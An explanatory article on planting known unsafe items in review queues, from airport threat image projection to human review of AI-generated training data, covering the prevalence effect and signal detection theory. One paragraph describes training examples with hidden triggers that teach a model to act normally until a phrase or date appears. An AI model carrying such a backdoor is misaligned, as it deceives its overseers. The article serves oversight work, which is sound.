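# Planting known unsafe items in review queues to measure and sustain reviewer recall

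## What does it mean to plant known unsafe items in a review queue?

Many organisations employ people to search long queues of mostly harmless material for the few items that could do damage. Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of bags, moderators read posts, and AI developers have people read examples that may be used to train a model. The reviewer flags each item as unsafe or passes it as safe. To measure how well the reviewer does this, whoever runs the queue plants items they already know are unsafe, without telling the reviewer which ones they are, and counts how many the reviewer flags.

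The method is useful because missed unsafe items are otherwise hard to detect. When a reviewer passes one, it goes out with the safe items and nobody has a reason to look at it again, whereas a colleague can recheck a safe item she flagged by mistake and clear it.

### A queue of 100,000 items

A reviewer is given a queue of 100,000 short texts, 25 of which are unsafe. At thirty seconds a text, reading the queue takes more than 800 hours. She flags 60 texts, and a careful second check shows that 20 of them are unsafe and 40 are not, so she has caught 20 of the 25. Now suppose the queue had held 200 unsafe texts and she had still caught only 20, again with 40 mistaken flags.

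| | Queue with 25 unsafe texts | Queue with 200 unsafe texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Flags confirmed as unsafe | 20 | 20 |
| Flags cleared as safe | 40 | 40 |
| Texts passed | 99,940 | 99,940 |
| Unsafe texts among those passed | 5 | 180 |
| Share of unsafe texts caught | 80% | 10% |

Her log contains only the top four rows, which are the same for both queues, so nobody could tell from it which queue she had reviewed. A manager who checked how often her flags were right would get one in three for either queue.

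*Recall* is the share of unsafe items that the reviewer catches, which is 80% in the queue with 25 unsafe texts and 10% in the queue with 200. (Airport studies call it the hit rate.) The *miss rate* is one minus recall, here 20% or 90%. A *false alarm* is a safe item that the reviewer flags as unsafe, and each queue has 40. *Prevalence* is the share of items in the queue that are unsafe, which is 0.025% (one in 4,000) in the first queue and 0.2% (one in 500) in the second. The manager can count false alarms from the log and the second check, but recall and prevalence both depend on the total number of unsafe items, which nobody knows.

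A second reader could check a sample of the texts the reviewer passed, but when unsafe items are this rare, that takes a great deal of reading. A random thousand of the 99,940 passed texts would contain, on average, 1.8 missed items if the reviewer missed 180, and 0.05 if she missed only five. With five, the second reader would have to read about 20,000 texts to expect to reach one missed item, and she may well overlook it too, because the material is just as dull for her.

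*Planted items* get round this because the organisers know how many there are. They are items known to be unsafe that the organisers put into the queue without telling the reviewer which they are. Suppose the organisers add 50. If she flags 40 of them, her recall is probably near 80%. If she flags five, it is probably nearer 10%, and the 20 real catches in her log are much less reassuring. The organisers keep a list of the planted items so that they can score her and remove them all afterwards, including the ones she missed.

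Psychologists were studying artificial signals as an aid to inspection work in the 1960s, and airports later made the practice routine. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was starting to install threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored X-ray images of threats into the images that screeners inspect. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the agency planned 1,200 such systems at 454 airports by the end of 2002.

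A reviewer's catch rate on planted items is a good estimate of her catch rate on real ones only if she is about as likely to catch either kind. If the planted items are cruder than the real ones, her score overstates her recall. The FAA considered this problem early. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) described a test of whether the projected images were as realistic as images of actual threats.

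### Measuring recall and sustaining it

According to Route Fifty, FAA officials hoped that fictional threats scattered through the working day would make screeners more diligent, and they wanted the software to record how each screener responded. The second aim was documented earlier. Two years before, the agency had withdrawn a plan to certify the companies that ran checkpoints. It explained in its notice, *Certification of Screening Companies* (1998), that certification first required a reliable and consistent way to measure screeners' performance. The agency expected projected images to provide one.

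The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which later took over airport screening in the United States, still has both aims. Its *Threat Image Projection* says that the images keep officers "focused and attentive" and that the tests let the TSA evaluate individual officers. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, a study of the same software, explains why the images might improve screeners' performance as well as measure it. The images make threats more common, and people are worse at detecting threats when they are rare. They also bring frequent feedback, which screeners would otherwise hardly ever get because they so seldom see real threats.

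Planting known unsafe items can both measure and sustain reviewer recall, but the two goals favor different designs. The 100,000-text queue illustrates where they conflict.

If the organisers mainly wanted to keep the reviewer alert, they would plant many unsafe items, perhaps 1,000, which would raise prevalence from 0.025% to about 1%. They would tell her straight after each planted item whether she had caught it. And since 1,000 convincing unsafe texts take a lot of work to produce, they would probably reuse them from one queue to the next.

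All of this can spoil the measurement. Her score reflects how she works at a prevalence of 1%, so if the organisers plant items in one week out of four, it is weak evidence of how she works in the other three, when unsafe items are forty times rarer. About 98 of every 100 unsafe texts she sees are now planted, and she learns from the instant feedback what planted texts look like. She may remember some from last month. Her score can then rise while her recall on the 25 real unsafe texts stays the same. She also has a motive to let this happen if the score has consequences, as it does at airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend remedial training.

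By contrast, organisers who only wanted to measure recall would plant few items, use each one once, make them as much like the real ones as they could, and say nothing until the queue was finished. Fifty planted items triple the prevalence to 0.075%, which is still so low that the reviewer's working day hardly changes, for better or worse. She still reads thousands of harmless texts in a row with no feedback, and 50 items give only a rough estimate of her recall.

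Planting items continuously resolves part of the conflict. If planted items arrive at the same rate every hour of every day, the reviewer's score reflects the same conditions under which she sees real unsafe items, and the difference in prevalence no longer distorts it. She may still recognize planted items, though, and frequent planting may still make her quicker to flag safe texts. If she flags one more safe text in every hundred, someone has to check about 1,000 extra false alarms for every 100,000 safe texts.

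Whether planted items sustain recall is a separate question. The FAA hoped they would keep screeners attentive, and the TSA states this as a purpose, but neither statement is a measurement. The probe-trials study describes training and monitoring as the software's main uses to date and treats a direct gain in catching rare targets as something still to test.

### Training data that a model has written

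Airports have used planted items for more than two decades. A newer kind of review queue contains *self-generated training data*, which is examples that an AI model writes and its developers then use to train the same model or a successor. There seems to be no published trial of planted items in this kind of queue.

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers to bring its output closer to the text in a set of examples, so the choice of examples largely determines how the model will behave. Good human-written examples are scarce in many fields, and developers increasingly have models write examples instead. Usually, a model produces examples in bulk, automatic filters discard some, people read some of the rest, and what remains goes into training.

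Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a pipeline in unusual detail in *X-Coder*. They wanted to train a model for competitive programming, which involves difficult, puzzle-like coding problems, on data that didn't directly use any real problem, solution or test. One model wrote the tasks. Two others wrote several candidate solutions to each task, and one of those two also wrote the test inputs. The model trained on this data didn't write any of it, so the data isn't strictly self-generated, but the stages are the same.

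The pipeline next used simple rules to drop tasks with very short descriptions, solutions whose code did not parse, and solutions that were too long. It ran all the candidate solutions on each test and took the majority output as correct. A stronger model then attempted the tasks, and the team discarded the roughly 37% on which it failed every test, reasoning that those tasks were probably ambiguous or incomplete.

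After that, people read only a small part of the set, which held about 200,000 worked solutions averaging more than 17,000 tokens each, including reasoning (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Wu and colleagues drew 150 tasks at random and checked by hand whether each task was well defined and whether its chosen solution and test outputs were correct. The solution was wrong in 19 of the 150 cases (12.7%). They also found that 94% of the incorrect test outputs came from a single fault that a program could detect, and they added a filter for it.

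A sample of 150 is plenty for a fault that affects one item in eight, but it has less than a 4% chance of containing even one example of a fault that affects one item in 4,000. The audit's three criteria were also about quality and did not include safety. To find rare unsafe items in a set of this size, people would need to read far more of it, which brings back the long queue and the reviewer whose misses nobody sees.

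Unsafe items that reviewers miss matter because a successor model trained on the data can pick up habits from them. The trained X-Coder models planned, checked and backtracked as they worked, and Wu and colleagues suggest that they learned these habits directly from the solutions they trained on. These habits are welcome, but nothing in the procedure prevents unwelcome ones from transferring too. If the successor then writes the next batch of examples, it could pass an unwelcome habit on to later models.

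### What the reviewer might be looking for

Unsafe items in a queue like this vary, and a reviewer can be good at finding one kind but very bad at finding another.

Anyone who reads openly harmful instructions, such as working directions for making a poison, can see what is wrong with them. Automatic filters presumably remove most of these first, so the ones that reach a person may be written in an unusual language or placed halfway through a story.

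Insecure code is harder to recognize because the program can run and do what the user asked for while still having a security hole. For example, a login page might paste whatever the visitor types straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own. A check that the program gives the right outputs, like the one in X-Coder, might not detect this flaw, and a reviewer with no security training might not either.

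Another kind of unsafe item is subtly false advice, such as a fluent, sensible page about a medicine that gives one wrong dose. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know the subject or look up the dose, and thirty seconds is too short to look it up.

Examples with a hidden trigger are the awkward case. They are intended to teach a model, or end up teaching it, to behave normally until a particular phrase or date appears in a request, and then to do something else. Each one may look like an ordinary request with a stray string of characters and a slightly strange reply. The pattern is visible only across many examples, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time among thousands of others may be unable to spot it. Organisers would also have to decide what counts as the planted item, and so whether the reviewer must flag every example that carries the trigger or only one.

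A single recall figure does not show how recall varies between types of unsafe item. Suppose 16 of the 25 unsafe texts in the queue are openly harmful instructions and nine are pieces of insecure code. A reviewer who catches all 16 and four of the nine has a recall of 80% overall but only 44% on insecure code. If the organisers had planted only openly harmful instructions, she might well have caught every one.

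## Why do reviewers miss unsafe items that are rare?

People who search for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare, even if each example is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs of objects and asked whether each picture contained a tool. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They rarely reported a tool that wasn't there (the false alarm rate was 0.03%).

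In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed common and rare kinds of target in the same search. Observers missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a less common kind and 52% of the rarest. So how often observers miss a target depends on how rare its kind is, as well as on how rare targets are in general.

Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* found the same pattern in millions of searches by players of an airport screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found those 30 only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how hard each one was to recognize. Still, 0.15% is high for a review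 queue. If nine of the 100,000 texts in the earlier example are insecure code, its prevalence is 0.009%.

### Two ways to miss something

The leading explanation is that as unsafe items become rarer, a reviewer's criterion gets stricter, so she wants more evidence before she flags anything, and she also gives up sooner on each item. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, call this the dual threshold model, because it has one threshold for identifying a target and another for quitting the search. In the case of the login page that pastes a visitor's typing into a database command, a reviewer might read that line and pass it as only slightly odd because her criterion is strict, or she might quit before reaching it.

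Response times support the second part. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people speed up with each run of correct "no tool" answers, until they stop looking in less time than it takes, on average, to find a tool. Eye tracking also supports it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at directly. It notes that people in laboratory searches also never looked directly at many of the rare targets they missed.

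A third reason may be that rarity weakens the guidance that sends the eyes to likely places first. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, extra trials with known targets reduced the prevalence effect by drawing people's eyes towards features of the target. The extra trials didn't change the criterion or the number of things people inspected.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

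In signal detection theory, a reviewer's ability to tell unsafe items from safe ones is separate from her readiness to flag items. The theory models her as giving every item a suspicion score and flagging those above a cutoff. The scores are noisy because a harmless cleaning guide may mention dangerous chemicals and a harmful text may read like homework.

Suppose the scores of safe items form a bell curve and the scores of unsafe items form another of the same width, further to the right. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks, in the same units. Recall is the share of the unsafe curve above the cutoff, which is Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The false-alarm rate is the share of the safe curve above the cutoff,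 which is Φ(−d′/2 − c). Raising the criterion lowers both recall and the false-alarm rate. To catch more unsafe items without raising more false alarms, the reviewer needs a larger d′.

Where should she put the cutoff? An item with score x is e^(d′x) times as likely under the unsafe curve as under the safe one. If a fraction p of the queue is unsafe, the odds that this item is unsafe are p/(1 − p) multiplied by e^(d′x). Suppose a miss and a false alarm cost the same, and she just wants to make as few errors as possible. Then she should flag the item when it is more likely unsafe than safe, which happens when x is above

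c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

If a reviewer's d′ is 2 and half the queue is unsafe, the formula gives c = 0, and she catches 84% of unsafe items. When 2% is unsafe, c rises to 1.95, and she catches about 17%. Her eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in both cases. The table gives the expected errors in a queue of 10,000 items, 200 of them unsafe, for a reviewer who keeps her old cutoff and for one who moves to the new ideal one.

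| | Cutoff stays at 0 | Cutoff moves to 1.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84% | 17% |
| Unsafe items missed | 32 | 166 |
| False alarms | 1,555 | 16 |
| All errors | about 1,590 | about 180 |

The stricter cutoff produces far fewer errors than the looser one, but only slightly fewer than the 200 that flagging nothing would produce. At the earlier queue's prevalence of one unsafe text in 4,000, the same ideal reviewer would catch fewer than one in a thousand of the unsafe texts.

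This result is so bad because it assumes that misses and false alarms are equally harmful, which is clearly wrong for dangerous material. If a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the ideal cutoff falls by ln(k)/d′. At a prevalence of 2%, a miss has to be 49 times as harmful as a false alarm to bring the cutoff back to zero. At one in 4,000, it has to be about 4,000 times as harmful, and whoever runs the queue then has to accept about 16,000 false alarms per 100,000 texts to reach 84% recall.

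Giving the two curves equal widths is a simplification too. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, note that when experimenters vary prevalence, a measure with a slope of 0.6 describes people's performance better than d′ does. A slope of 0.6 means that the scores of unsafe items are more spread out than those of safe ones, with some threats obvious and others almost invisible. With that slope and a comparable overall separation between the curves, the ideal reviewer's recall falls from about 80% to about 45% as prevalence drops from 50% to 2%. This is still a large loss, but much smaller than in the simple model, where recall falls to 17%.

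### Are the misses just hasty answers?

Two years after the tool experiment, Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that observers often see the rare target but have answered too fast. After pressing "absent" dozens of times in a row, an observer presses it again and notices the hammer as the picture disappears.

In one experiment, 20 young adults searched arrays of three to 18 objects for a tool. Each person did 1,000 searches in which 2% of the arrays contained a tool, and fewer searches at 10% and 50%. Half could press a key during the next search to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before corrections, they had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the other group. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses.

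Response times were consistent with this. In the group without the key, responses leading up to a miss were 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a catch. People also slowed down right after a miss, even though nobody had told them they had missed anything.

It is less certain how much of the prevalence effect corrections remove. Even after the corrections, the miss rate was 4% when tools were common and 10% when they were rare. That difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, this does not show that there was no difference. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with searches of realistic X-ray images of luggage, where the option to correct did not eliminate the effect. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) reviewed this and later work and concluded that letting people correct themselves reduces misses but leaves part of the effect in place.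 An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but reviewers would still miss many rare targets.

Fleck and Mitroff's figures also allow a comparison with the ideal reviewer. The average error rates of the group without the key imply a d′ of about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, so sensitivity hardly changed. The criterion rose by about 0.8, while the equal-cost ideal would have risen by about 1.0. People moved in the direction the model recommends, but not as far. (They were already stricter than the model when tools were common, and so they still missed more of the rare tools than it would have.)

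Fleck and Mitroff warned participants that tools would be rare, told them to resist answering "absent" automatically and asked them to treat the task like airport security. Misses still tripled when participants had no correction key. This fits the claim in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over the effect.

### Cancers in a hospital's normal workload

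The laboratory observers took less than three seconds per picture on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. A study of radiologists at work is therefore a better guide to slow, expert review. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran one at a large hospital by planting items, and reported it in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*.

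Researchers took 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not, gave them fictitious names and records, and added them one at a time to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but they did not know which cases were planted. The software identified a case as a test only if the radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report. At this pace, the planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. At least nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

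The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% in the laboratory session. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six, so all 15 were visible. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

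The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have narrowed the gap. But it could also have made them more willing to flag cases, because a false alarm in a laboratory doesn't send a healthy woman for more tests. In the clinic, only one person read each planted case, so the 30% is based on 50 readings by 14 people. Still, the same cases couldn't be tested at high prevalence in a working clinic, because the staff would notice at once that half their patients had cancer.

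These radiologists' error rates imply that they shifted their criterion by roughly 0.4, much less than the 2.6 or more that the formula gives when misses and false alarms are equally bad. At 1% prevalence, a reader with their sensitivity who followed the formula would catch about 5% of cancers at most, whereas they caught 70%. They presumably shifted less because they know that a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up. The same error rates imply that d′ was lower in the clinic, about 1.4 compared with 1.8, so a stricter criterion may not explain all of the extra misses. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, similarly describes the prevalence effect as largely, but not entirely, a shift in criterion.

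### Time on task is a different problem

Tiredness and rarity are separate causes of missed items. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection over time on a monitoring task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss submarines about half an hour into a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock for two hours and report when its hand jumped two positions instead of one. Their detection also dropped after 30 minutes.

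A signal on that clock appeared only briefly, so an observer whose attention lapsed missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the reader chooses to move on. A text in a review queue does too. The prevalence effect still appears under those conditions, and it need not build up over a shift. A fresh reviewer who expects few unsafe items can have a strict criterion for flagging from her first text.

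Evidence from real workplaces supports the vigilance decrement less strongly than its reputation suggests. Buser and colleagues compared airport screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time with screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and take a break when they wanted. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the two groups detected the same share of projected threat images. Because the second group could stop when tired, the result is weak evidence about people who have to keep working.

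Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' data cover more than a million women and 360 experts who read mammograms in England at their own pace. Over 200 consecutive cases, the share of women the experts called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Reviewers also become quicker and less inclined to flag when unsafe items are rare, but here the share of cancers detected did not measurably change. In similar data from Norway, the same changes may have led experts to miss slightly more cancers. Over the first 100 cases, cancer detections fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19%.

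A rest break may not help much if a reviewer misses unsafe items mainly because they are rare. In the English data, the experts were more willing to call women back at the start of a session, especially after a long break, but they did not find more cancers.

### When the category widens instead

Rarity can also lead people to flag too many items, whereas the prevalence effect leads them to miss some. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to sort things, one at a time, into two categories that shade into each other, and then made one category rarer. Caruso and colleagues recount that people who got no feedback began to include cases in the rarer category that they would previously have left out. This is called *prevalence-induced concept change*. In a review queue, it would mean that a moderator who sees fewer and fewer threats starts to count rude remarks as threatening, and so makes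 more false alarms.

Feedback seems to determine which of the two happens. In a conference poster, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who were told after each trial whether they were right missed a larger share of the Ts at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner. Among another 98 people, who got no feedback, the miss rate showed no reliable change and false alarms rose. Cox suggests that feedback makes people confident that targets really are rare, while people without it may suspect that they are missing some. However, a prevalence of 20% is far higher than one in 4,000, so it isn't clear that the same thing would happen in a real queue.

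Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed three times as many rare tools even without feedback, but a message on the screen told them before each set of trials how common tools would be. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people identifying cancerous cells, concludes that feedback can set the direction when people have no prior knowledge of the prevalence. The effect probably depends on how common people believe the targets to be, and feedback is one way they find out. Caruso and colleagues review other work that supports this. In a mammogram task where cancers were rare, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too ready to flag.

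The widening also occurs less consistently in search tasks than in sorting tasks. In the cell study and another on spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the strict bias but did not produce a reliable shift in the opposite direction.

### What changes when the items are texts

Most of this evidence comes from images, and people may behave differently when reading text, but both mechanisms have obvious counterparts there. Ending the search early corresponds to skimming. A reviewer who has read hundreds of long, harmless solutions like X-Coder's has good reason to stop after the first page of the next one. She would then miss harmful instructions halfway through a story, even if she would have recognized them had she read that far.

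A stricter criterion lowers recall most when unsafe items are hard to tell from safe ones. Suppose a reviewer's d′ is 4 for openly harmful instructions, 2 for insecure code and 1 for subtly false medical advice. At 2% prevalence, if she used the criterion that minimizes total errors, she would catch 85% of the harmful instructions, 17% of the insecure code and almost none of the false medical advice. Real reviewers would probably catch more, as the radiologists did, but they should still catch harmful instructions most often and false medical advice least often.

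"Unsafe" is also a much vaguer category than "contains a hammer", so concept change is a more serious possibility for text than for X-rays. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that as clear symptoms became less common, participants counted milder ones as mental illness, although the effects were small. Reviewers of training data might likewise start to flag blunt or tasteless examples when dangerous ones become scarce.

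The direction in which a text reviewer's standard drifts may depend on the feedback she gets. If a second checker tells her about her mistaken flags, but nobody can tell her about the unsafe texts she passed, every correction pushes her towards flagging less. If she gets no feedback, she may start to count more kinds of text as unsafe. A rise in flags could then mean that the model is writing more unsafe texts, or that it is writing fewer and she has widened the category. A second checker can tell which has happened only if their own standard has not changed.

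## How do airports plant threat images among passengers' bags?

Most airports worldwide now use threat image projection (TIP) to counter the prevalence effect, according to *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025). *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes the procedure at one European airport, where 728 cabin baggage screeners responded to about 1.2 million projected threats over four years.

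In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe the procedure at one European airport, where 728 cabin baggage screeners responded to about 1.2 million projected threat images over four years.

### From the library to the screen

A screener at this airport logs in to an X-ray workstation with her own user ID and usually inspects images for about 20 minutes before she moves to another position at the checkpoint. If the software selects a passenger's rucksack for a projection, it draws a threat at random from a library of stored X-ray images, perhaps a knife, and merges it into the live image of the rucksack at a random position. The screener sees a single picture of a rucksack with a knife in it.

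If she spots the knife, she presses a button. The software immediately shows a message that the knife was a projection, and records a hit. She then has to inspect the rucksack again without the knife, because the passenger may have packed something dangerous.

If the screener doesn't respond to a projection within a set time, the software records a miss and displays a message that she overlooked it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). If she presses the button for a bag that has no projection, the message tells her so, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

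| | Bag with a projection | Bag without a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Screener presses the button | Message, recorded hit, second look at the bag | Message, then a search of the bag |
| Screener does not press it | Message, recorded miss | No message, and the bag goes through |

Most bags have no projection and go through without a message. These include any bag with a real threat that the screener misses, so the system tells her when she misses a planted threat but not when she misses a real one.

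Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may take the message that a bag has no projection to mean that the bag is safe. Frequent covert tests, in which an instructed person tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, give screeners a reason to expect real threats too.

### How many images, and how often

The airport used two types of X-ray machine, one showing each bag from a single angle and the other from two. Each type had its own library of about 1,000 threat images. Since each object appeared from four angles, a library held about 250 different objects. The airport told the researchers that it replaced at least 10% of the images every year. At that minimum rate, about 60% of a library could still be in use after four years.

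Improvised bombs made up 60% to 65% of the images, and guns, knives and other items made up the rest. If the software drew every image equally often, a screener's overall score mostly reflected her recall on bombs. She could be poor at finding knives without lowering that score much.

Airports generally project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. The target at this airport was 2.9%, or about one bag in 34. The average screener responded to 345 projections in half a year, which implies that she inspected roughly 12,000 bags. Screeners at the large European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied missed about 12% of projected threats.

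By these figures, airports come close to the design for keeping reviewers alert. In the earlier queue of 100,000 texts, that design used 1,000 planted items, and the design for measuring recall used 50. An airport's rate of 2.9% would add about 2,900 planted items, with instant feedback on each one and the same images returning from month to month. But airports run the software all the time, so the scores at least reflect screeners' normal working conditions.

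### Merged threats and prepared bags

European rules call the knife in the rucksack a *fictional threat image*, a stored picture of a threat merged into the image of a real passenger's bag. The software can instead show a *combined threat image*, a stored picture of a whole bag with the threat already inside. This appears between the images of real bags, and no physical bag corresponds to it.

Images of prepared bags would not work at an ordinary cabin checkpoint, because the screener sits beside the machine, can see the passengers and their luggage, and would notice a suitcase on the screen that nobody had put on the belt. Screeners of checked baggage often work in a separate room and see only the images. European rules allow prepared bags only where screeners cannot see what goes into the machine and cannot tell that an image might be planted.

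Where airports can use them, prepared bags help measurement because staff can vet every image before a screener sees it and discard those that look unrealistic or are far too easy or too hard. Staff can't vet a merged image in advance, because the combination of threat, bag and position doesn't exist until it appears on the screen. A knife may land in an empty corner or behind a laptop, so one screener may get easier images than another by chance. Some combinations also look artificial; in Riz à Porta and colleagues' work, about one in six did.

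Hofer and Schwaninger describe a library for checked baggage that took advantage of this. Police experts chose 64 improvised bombs to represent different types. The library paired each bomb with eight bags, which eight screening experts had rated for difficulty. It also included every bag without its bomb, for a total of just over 1,000 images, half of them safe. The software showed about one of these images for every 30 bags.

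The second advantage is that the safe half lets staff count false alarms. Staff know these prepared bags are harmless, so a screener who flags one has made a mistake. Merged projections don't allow this count, because without the threat, the image shows only the passenger's own bag, and nobody knows in advance what is in it.

Cabin systems count how often a screener presses the button when there is no projection. Among 333 cabin screeners whom Hofer and Schwaninger studied, this rate ranged from 0% to 19%. It is a poor measure of false alarms because it includes real finds, such as guns, and Buser and colleagues note that many of these rejections are for ordinary breaches of the rules, such as a bottle that is too large. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording real finds separately and subtracting them. The software they examined also kept no record of the bags that screeners correctly passed,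 so they had to estimate their number from the average projection rate.

A score that leaves out false alarms cannot separate sensitivity from the criterion. Suppose two screeners of checked baggage each catch 80% of the prepared bombs, but one flags 2% of the safe prepared bags and the other flags 15%. Their d′ values are about 2.9 and 1.9, so the first is much better at telling bombs from harmless objects. The second catches as many only because she flags bags more readily. A cabin system that records only hits and misses would give both screeners the same score.

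Prepared bags are easier to recognize on a second viewing than merged images, because the whole picture repeats, while a merged knife appears in a different bag each time. European rules therefore require the system and the size of its library to reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same prepared bag twice within 12 months. If software draws purely at random from 1,000 images, a screener is more likely than not to see a repeat within the first 40. To avoid repeats, the software has to track which images each screener has seen, or the library has to be enormous.

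### What the rules require and what the scores are for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains the main European rules on threat image projection (TIP). The version in force in January 2020 requires threats to appear at varied positions, with no sign of a projection until the feedback message appears. That message must not cover the image of the bag, and it stays on the screen until the screener clears it. The system must also show a message when a projection has visibly failed.

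Under the regulation, every screener must log in with a unique identifier, and the system must keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that projections are realistic and that image libraries are up to date. Operators must be able to set the share of images that contain a projection, but the published text gives no figure. The UK Department for Transport lists the image libraries it has approved for screening equipment.

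According to Buser and colleagues, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold must do extra training under EU rules, and often have to recertify before they return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required a standardised image test and checks of theoretical knowledge and practical performance for recertification, so a good TIP score alone is not enough.

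In the United States, the federal security director responsible for each airport must review TIP results every month and send low scorers for remedial training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The TSA does not publish the score officers must reach.

Airports can also use the scores to compare equipment. They might divide screeners into two groups with similar average scores, give one group a new machine and see whether that group's performance changes. Individual scores don't need to be as precise for this as for deciding whether to retrain someone, because errors partly cancel out across a group.

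Scores also help maintain the library. The TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone catches with a harder one, and it may reassess an image that people often miss in case it is unrealistically difficult. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when average recall approaches 90%, because almost everyone then gets a high score and the differences between screeners disappear. But a harder library lowers scores even if screeners are as good as before. To know whether its screeners have improved, an airport would need to keep some images unchanged and compare recall on those.

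### The missing American scores

The TSA kept TIP results in a national database and required every airport to send them each month. When GAO asked for the data for fiscal years 2009 to 2014, it found reporting incomplete in every year. The worst year was 2013, when nearly 14% of airports, or about 60 of the almost 440 that the TSA regulated, sent no results.

By 2014, all airports in the two risk categories that generally have the most passengers were reporting again. The share of the smallest airports that sent no results was generally higher in 2013 and 2014 than in earlier years. Other airports may have sent only part of their results. TSA officials said it would be hard to work out how much was missing because they did not know which machines each airport was using at any given time.

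TSA officials gave several reasons for the gaps. Between 2009 and 2012, some airports installed new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the TIP software, and projections on those machines stayed off for a long time. Many older machines could project threats but could not upload the results automatically. Staff had to download the results and submit them by hand, and at some airports they didn't. Some airports had only seasonal flights or had lost their commercial flights, but officials could not say how many of the gaps this explained.

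Where projections were off, screeners got no planted threats or feedback, so the airport lost both the measurement and any benefit to alertness. Where projections ran but staff failed to submit the results, screeners still got the threats and feedback, and their local managers could still see the scores. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said they used TIP results to decide who needed training.

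The national database did not distinguish between these cases, and the TSA had no regular process for checking whether every airport had submitted its results. GAO considered the data too incomplete to describe national trends. It also pointed out that the TSA was using the same data to decide which images to keep in the library, and could not be sure that screeners at every airport were getting the required remedial training.

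The TSA accepted GAO's recommendations. In October 2016 it issued a new directive and handbook and began sending its regional offices monthly lists of airports with missing results. The October list named four airports in one region. Officials obtained the results from three, and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any.

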